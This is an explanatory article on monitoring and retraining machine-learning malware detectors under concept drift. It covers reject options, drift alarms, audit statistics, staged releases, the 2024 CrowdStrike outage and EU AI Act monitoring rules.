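The detector learns by trial and error from rewards. A correct verdict earns points, and a wrong one loses the same number. Malicious apps count ten times as much as benign ones, because they make up about a tenth of the data, and recent apps count more than old ones. For a malicious app worth 30 points, the detector gains 30 for flagging it and loses 30 for missing it. Rejecting the app, which means giving no verdict, earns 3 points if the detector would have missed it and loses 300 if the detector would have caught it. Each rejection also carries a fixed penalty.

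Under these rewards, rejecting an app is never the best choice. If the detector's likely verdict is wrong, rejecting earns a tenth of what the opposite verdict would, and if it is right, rejecting loses ten times as much. A perfectly trained detector would therefore never reject an app. Rejections must come from imperfect learning, which may be why their number is so hard to control. An earlier version of *DRMD*, from 2025, reports tests in which rejected apps were the only source of new labels. The average number rejected ranged from fewer than 3 a month to 947, depending on the dataset, the features and the penalty. A variant with a fixed labelling budget keeps the number of labels constant by adding uncertain apps when there are too few rejections and dropping some rejected apps when there are too many.

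The published version reports an average gain in area under time (AUT) of 8.66 points on a 100-point scale when the detector only classifies, and 10.90 when it can also reject. These averages include some losses. In the 2025 version, DRMD trailed the best standard detector by 8 points on apps from 2015 to 2018 when both used the Drebin features and 400 labels a month. Its largest leads came with a much smaller set of features, on which the standard detectors did very badly.

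Herzog and colleagues tested DRMD independently, and it had the highest F1 of all the methods they compared at every labelling budget. But with 400 labels a month, its F1 averaged only 43.5 and fell by almost a point a month.

### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

Retraining takes computing time, and the team has to check each new version before release, so it may prefer to retrain only when a drift test raises an alarm. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with constant retraining and with no retraining in 400 experiments.

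In each experiment, the researchers trained models to distinguish between two of the five largest malware families in an Android dataset. They divided one family's samples into batches of 50 in date order. Under constant retraining, they trained a new model for every batch, using 30 of its samples and 30 from the other family. Under alarm-driven retraining, they kept the current model until a drift test detected a change in the batches. They tried all 20 ordered pairs of families, four types of model and three drift tests.

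The new drift test uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the samples in one batch. If a later batch has a very different ratio of samples outside the boundary to samples inside it, the test raises an alarm. The other two tests look for changes in how well the samples form clusters, and for a significant maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between successive batches. These are the average results for a small neural network, with typical settings for each test:

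| When the model was retrained | Accuracy | Retrainings saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| Every batch | 96.7% | None |
| One-class alarm | 94.9% | Over 65% |
| Clustering alarm | 94.8% | Over 58% |
| MMD alarm | 93.8% | Over 69% |

The one-class alarm therefore avoided about two-thirds of the retraining and lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. This is promising, but the experiments did not compare it with retraining on every third batch without a drift test, which would also have avoided about two-thirds of the retraining. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the alarms came at good times to retrain or whether any moderately frequent retraining would have done as well.

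The set-up was also easier than real use. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned their models on the test samples, which they say gives an upper bound on performance. They also chose the drift tests' settings by the resulting accuracy, which a team could not know in advance. Correct labels were available as soon as an alarm sounded. The models also had to tell two malware families apart, which is a different task from telling malware from benign software. In that task, a harmless update can set off an alarm, and a small new malware family can fail to set one off.

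The saving is only in computing. Analysts' time is probably scarcer for a malware team, and an alarm saves that time only if the team also stops labelling between alarms. The team would then have fewer labels to help it notice drift that the alarm missed.

### What retraining can damage

A retrained detector can be worse than the one it replaces, for example because of forgetting, where a model becomes unable to recognise old malware as it learns about new malware. A warm start on the full training set limits forgetting because that set still includes the old samples. Many methods retrain only on recent data, which often improves their test results. In the 2025 version of DRMD, retraining on a sliding window of the newest apps raised AUT in all four set-ups tested, but it also raised the number of labels requested in each.

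Tests like these can hardly detect forgetting, because they use only newly arrived apps. A detector that no longer recognized a malware family from five years ago would score just as well until somebody used that malware again. Alam and colleagues suggest keeping a store of older samples, balanced between the classes, and mixing some into each retraining. Testing each new version on a fixed collection of old families would show whether this works.

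Retraining can also increase false positives, which the detection rate doesn't measure. When Chen and colleagues used CADE's distance to choose 50 apps a month to label, the linear detector's false positive rate averaged 12.9%, compared with 0.6% for uncertainty sampling. At 100 labels a month, the rate with CADE's distance fell to 1.0%, so the problem may lie in retraining on a small and very unusual set of apps.

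Wrong labels do lasting harm because they stay in the training data. Early labels tend to mark new malware as benign, so a team that retrains on new files too soon trains its detector to miss that malware. Hierarchical contrastive learning also needs a family name for every malicious sample, and antivirus companies do not always agree on family names.

An attacker can also try to manipulate the training data, which is called poisoning. Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker could submit apps designed to look uncertain, so that the selection rule picks them for labelling. Even when labelled correctly, such apps could gradually shift the detector's rule until it misses other malware. Every active learning method they know of shares this weakness, and they call defending against it an open problem. Self-labelling is probably more exposed, since no analyst looks at the files.

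### Whether the features need updating

Retraining usually changes the weight a detector gives to each feature but not the list of features. Keeping the same list seems risky on Android, where new functions, libraries and web addresses appear constantly. *Is It Overkill?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) tested whether a team also needs to update the list.

One study retrained a neural network every month on the previous three months of data, using about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021. One version always used the 20,000 features selected in early 2015, while the other used 20,000 features selected afresh each month. Their F1 scores were almost identical for seven years, and the version with fixed features was slightly ahead towards the end. The result was the same with a quarter of the training data, with 10,000 or 50,000 features, and on Windows files from 2017 and 2018.

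Over that time, the number of distinct features seen so far grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million, and by the end of 2021 only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still appeared in any current app. Those features were evidently enough, perhaps because retraining can change the weight each one gets. The detector that missed the Dnotua family, for example, already had the relevant features and needed only new labels to give them more weight.

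This finding depends on good labels. The network in the main experiment had correct labels for all its training apps. When *Is It Overkill?* tested detectors that update themselves continuously, new features made little difference when the labels were correct but mattered when they were less accurate. A team that relies on pseudo-labels therefore has more reason to refresh its features.

Another approach is to design features that stay useful for longer. APIGraph groups Android functions that do similar things and treats each group as one feature. If malware authors replace one function for sending data with a similar one, the feature stays the same. In the data Alam and colleagues used, this grouping left 1,159 features, compared with 16,978 in the Drebin set. A detector that was never retrained had an F1 of 66.5 with the grouped features and 44.9 with the Drebin ones, but the two sets came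 from different apps in different years, so the comparison is weak evidence about the features themselves.

A smaller feature set is not necessarily better. The 2025 version of DRMD also tested a set of 379 features designed to resist deliberate manipulation. Without retraining or rejection, its AUT was 8 to 16 points lower with these than with 10,000 Drebin features on the same apps. The small set may leave out information that helps identify later malware, and retraining on the same features cannot restore it.

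## Running a monitoring programme

After choosing its drift tests and retraining method, a company still has to decide who reads the alarms and what those people may do about them. There is little tested advice on this. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, 57 of them from outside academic publishing, and divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Software now does most of the observing, detecting and notifying, but people still do much of the setting up, investigating and responding. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation of it and only nine evaluated it in live use.

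Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 people who work with machine learning for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), and 77% of them monitored their systems. About 40% said finding and fixing a problem took from three days to more than a week. Some described alert fatigue, where false alarms add to people's workload and wear them down. Security and compliance made up only 1% of the goals that respondents gave for using machine learning, so antivirus companies may well respond faster.

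The US standards agency NIST has published a list of unsolved problems in monitoring AI, but not yet instructions for doing it. The list, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants wanted trusted standards and better access to correct labels. They did not agree on how often to check a system, and one asked who can act if a check finds something. The document is mainly about generative AI, though NIST considers its concepts relevant to other machine learning.

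### A schedule for one detector

There is no standard to follow, so the schedule below is one reasonable arrangement, and its figures are invented. A malware detector scans a million files a day, of which 5,000 are malicious. It catches 4,500 of these, misses 500, and wrongly flags about 1,000 benign files. About 0.05% of the files it passes are malicious.

For each file, the company logs:

- the time and the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents
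- the score, the verdict and any novelty score
- the versions of the detector, the threshold and the software that extracts features
- how many customers' machines hold the file
- every label the file receives, with its date and source

The team keeps old labels when new ones arrive, because it may later need to know what it could have known at the time. At a kilobyte per file, the log grows by about a gigabyte a day.

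| When | What the team checks | Who gets the alarm | What that person may do at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly | Missing features, sandbox failures, crashes, number of flags from each detector version | Engineer on duty | Stop a release or roll back to the previous version |
| Hourly | Flagged files that are present on many machines | Malware analyst on duty | Release a harmless file from quarantine |
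| Daily | Rejected files, groups of similar novel files, complaints, misses found by audits | Malware analyst on duty | Quarantine a group of files or add a temporary rule |
| Monthly | Detection and false positive rates, drift in the inputs, results on a fixed set of old malware families | Owner of the detector | Change the threshold or order retraining |

The people on duty can take only actions that are quick to undo. Rolling back to the previous version helps if the latest release caused the problem, but it is the wrong response to drift, because the previous version was trained on even older files. A temporary rule blocks one malware family by a specific trait, such as a web address it contacts, until a retrained detector can catch it. The rule needs an expiry date, since harmless programs may later share the trait.

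A threshold change affects every file. Raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would add about 1,000 wrongly flagged files a day, so the owner should make this decision using the monthly figures. A drift alarm alone should lead to an investigation, not retraining, because a harmless software update or a broken sandbox can also cause one.

Hourly checks need strict alarm thresholds. A check runs 720 times in a 30-day month, so at the 5% significance level it would raise about 36 false alarms. To get about one a month, the team needs a level of about 0.14%. But slow responses let more malware through. If a detector received 5,000 malicious files a day and its detection rate fell from 90% to 50%, it would miss 2,000 more files a day, or 6,000 more if the team took three days to respond.

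### What a random audit can find

The most direct way to look for misses is to pick passed files at random and examine them. If a share r of the passed files is malicious, then for an audit of n files:

chance of finding none = (1 − r)ⁿ

If the true rate r is 0.05%, an audit of n = 200 files has a 90% chance of finding nothing. To work out which rates a clean audit rules out, the team sets that chance to 5% and solves for r. The answer is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

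| Files audited, all benign | Rates ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of a clean audit if the true rate is 0.05% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | Above 1.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% | 61% |
| 6,000 | Above 0.05% | 5% |

A rate of 1.5% would mean about 15,000 missed files a day. The detector catches 4,500 a day, so its detection rate would be 23%. A clean audit of 200 files is therefore compatible with both a perfect detector and one that misses about three-quarters of all malware.

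Ruling out a rate of 0.05% takes about 6,000 labels, or 200 a day for a month, and all of them have to be benign. If the true rate were 0.025%, a sample of 6,000 files would still have a 78% chance of including at least one miss. With one miss, the team would need about 9,500 labels in total to rule out 0.05%.

Audits are also slow to detect a moderate decline. In a normal month, 6,000 labels include about three misses. If the team raises an alarm at seven or more, it gets a false alarm in about 3% of normal months. But if the average number of misses doubled, the alarm would sound in only 39% of months. A collapse is easier to notice. If the detection rate fell to 50%, the audit would find a miss every two days on average and reach seven in about two weeks, plus the time the labels take to become trustworthy.

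### Cheaper ways to find misses

The team can find more misses by auditing files that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 10,000 passed files with the highest scores contain 400 of the day's 500 misses. Auditing 100 of these would find four misses on average, while auditing 100 of the other 990,000 would almost certainly find none.

Simply dividing four misses by 200 files would give a rate of 2%, which is 40 times too high. To correct for this, the team gives more weight to files that were less likely to be picked:

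estimated misses = the sum, over the misses found, of 1 / (chance of picking that file)

Each high-scoring file had a 1 in 100 chance of being audited, so the four misses among them count as 400. A miss among the other files would count as 9,900, but the audit finds one on only about one day in a hundred. The estimate is right on average, but usually too low and occasionally far too high. If the team audited only high-scoring files, the other 990,000 would have no chance of selection, and weighting could not correct for their absence.

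Late rescans mostly use computing time instead of analysts' time. The team takes 6,000 random files that the detector classified as harmless two months ago, runs current antivirus products on them, and has analysts check only the files that a product now flags. This avoids many of the mistakes in early labels. But it finds only malware that at least one product now detects, so the count of missed malware is probably too low. The count also reflects the detector's performance two months ago.

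Incident reports reveal misses that have already harmed someone. They over-represent malware that people notice, such as ransomware that demands payment, because victims of spyware may never know they were infected. According to a participant quoted by Rao and colleagues, people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback unless they are unhappy. Some people may not know how to report a problem. A rise in reports could also come from one large customer hiring a security team, so the monitoring team should count how many separate customers are reporting.

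### Dividing the analysts' time

Suppose the team has 40 analyst hours a day. For most audited files, an analyst spends three minutes reading a sandbox report. Only the suspicious ones get a full examination, which takes half an hour.

| Work | Hours a day | Cases a day | Malicious files found a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected files | 20 | 40 | 8 |
| Random audit | 12 | 200, with 4 full examinations | 0.1 |
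| Complaints and incident reports | 8 | 16 | 2 |

The rejection threshold has to be strict enough to select only 40 files in a million, or the queue will grow. Complaints should be handled in order of the number of machines affected, since a false positive on a program that 10,000 customers use is more urgent than one on a program with a single user.

Random audits look like a poor use of time because reviewers find one malicious file per 120 hours, compared with one per 2.5 hours when they review rejected files. A manager who kept moving hours to whichever work finds the most malicious files per hour would soon end the audits.

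Reviews of rejected files and customer complaints cover only files that a monitor flagged as doubtful or that a customer noticed. If a detector confidently scores a new spyware family as benign and its victims do not complain, analysts may never see it, and the figures for rejected files and complaints will look normal.

The minimum size of the audit depends on how bad a failure the company wants to notice, and how soon. At a detection rate of 50%, about 0.25% of passed files are malicious, and the team needs about 1,200 labels for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. To finish within a week, it must label about 170 files a day. During an outbreak, the team might cut the audit to 50 files a day, which may be acceptable for a short time, but reaching 1,200 labels would then take 24 days.

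### Silent trials and staged release

Before replacing the old detector with a retrained one, the company can run both on incoming files and act only on the old one's results, much as Tesla tests driving software in shadow mode. To compare their accuracy, analysts need to label only the files on which the two versions disagree, because on the rest both are right or both are wrong.

Suppose that in one day the new version flags 800 files that the old one passes, and passes 600 that the old one flags. Analysts examine 100 random files from each group and find 40 malicious files among the new flags and 10 among the dropped ones. The new version would catch about 320 more malicious files and lose about 60, which raises the detection rate from 90% to about 95%. It would also add about 480 false positives and remove about 540. These estimates require 200 labels, far fewer than the team would need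 to measure either version's detection rate by random audit.

A silent trial can't reveal malware that both versions miss, or show how attackers will respond to the new one. Labels given too early can also make the new version look worse than it is.

The next step is to release the new version in stages, perhaps to the company's own computers, then 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone. After each stage, engineers wait and look for crashes, unusual numbers of quarantined files and complaints. The size of a stage limits what they can find. A fault that crashes every machine shows up almost at once in a group of 1,000 machines. But if the new version wrongly blocks a payroll program that one machine in 10,000 uses, there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 has that program.

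During the waits, customers who still have the old version don't get the new one's extra detections, up to 260 a day here. The waits can be shorter for a temporary rule against an active attack than for a retrained detector, but skipping them altogether is dangerous.

To be able to roll back an update, the company has to keep the old detector with its threshold and the software that computes its features, since the same score may mean different things in different versions. It also needs a way to restore files that the new version wrongly quarantined.

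### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, a faulty content update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Hospitals and airlines were among the organisations affected. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update contained behavioural rules, which are separate from the machine learning models in the same product. Model drift was therefore not the cause, but temporary rules and retrained detectors carry the same risk if a company sends them to everyone at once.

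CrowdStrike released the update to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update added rules of a type that could refer to 21 pieces of information about activity on a computer, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never had to read it. One of the new rules required a specific value, so the software tried to read past the end of its list, which crashed Windows.

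Several safeguards had failed to catch the mismatch. The program that checks new rules also assumed there would be 21 values. A stress test had passed, and several earlier rules of the same type had worked on customers' machines, but none of these had used the 21st value. Their success was therefore weak evidence that this update was safe.

Rolling back a bad update can stop it from spreading but may not repair the damage already done. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. That protected machines that had not yet received it, but many others were already stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting. It took until July 29 for about 99% of the company's Windows installations to be back online.

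In response, CrowdStrike added stages to its releases of such rules. Each rule must now pass a trial on a small group before moving to larger ones, with a wait after each step. Customers can also choose when and where to receive updates. If the first stage had contained 1% of the machines that crashed, and engineers had stopped the release there, about 85,000 machines would have crashed. These faults appeared so quickly that even a short wait would probably have been enough to catch them.

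### What EU law requires

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, usually the companies that developed the systems, to monitor AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk after release. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. They also need a written monitoring plan, and the monitoring effort should be in proportion to the system's risks.

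The article does not specify which tests to run or how often. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Commission must publish guidance by September 2, 2027, including a voluntary template for the plan.

Article 72 takes effect on August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists it as in force from that date for some products. But the 2026 regulation postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. These rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Until they apply, Article 72 will probably have little practical effect, because providers have no applicable requirements to check their systems against.

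Even after those dates, it will probably not apply to an ordinary malware scanner or spam filter. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers safety components, but ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, a system that watches an electricity grid's communication networks and alerts staff to malware is not high-risk. A system that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data to support decisions about shutdowns is high-risk.

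Article 72 does not cover self-driving cars either, because the Act leaves road vehicles mainly to separate vehicle laws. The 2026 regulation treated machinery similarly, but the Commission must add matching requirements, including monitoring, to the machinery rules by August 2, 2028. A detector that stops a factory robot when a person comes too close could therefore be subject to monitoring requirements under those rules.

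### What to disclose

Customers and regulators need to know how well a company monitors its detector, but attackers can read the documents that tell them. Attackers could still learn about the detector even if the company kept everything secret. *Trident* (2026), a paper on detecting malware with language models, cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools.

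Secrecy can still make attackers' testing slower and more expensive. A company has good reason to keep its exact thresholds, feature weights and temporary rules private. If attackers knew the score above which files go to an analyst, they could aim just below it. Detailed scores help them more than a plain verdict would, because they can see whether each small change has helped and not just whether the file got through.

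A random audit is much safer to disclose. If the company announces that it examines 200 of the roughly one million files its detector passes each day, an attacker learns that each file has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection but can't lower it. This works only if the choice is random and the malware can't recognise the sandbox that examines it.

The company can also publish its detection and false positive rates, as long as it gives the dates, the number of labels and how long it waited for them. "No misses found" means little without the size of the audit. Customers should also know how to report a wrong verdict and delay an update. Independent auditors could see the thresholds and rules under a confidentiality agreement.

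Companies have less incentive to publish their failures. In the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants mentioned a lack of incentives to report incidents, and much of the relevant information is proprietary. CrowdStrike published its technical account 18 days after the outage, when it was under heavy public pressure. The account explains the missing 21st value and the failed checks in detail, but attackers can learn little from it about which behaviour the rules were meant to detect.
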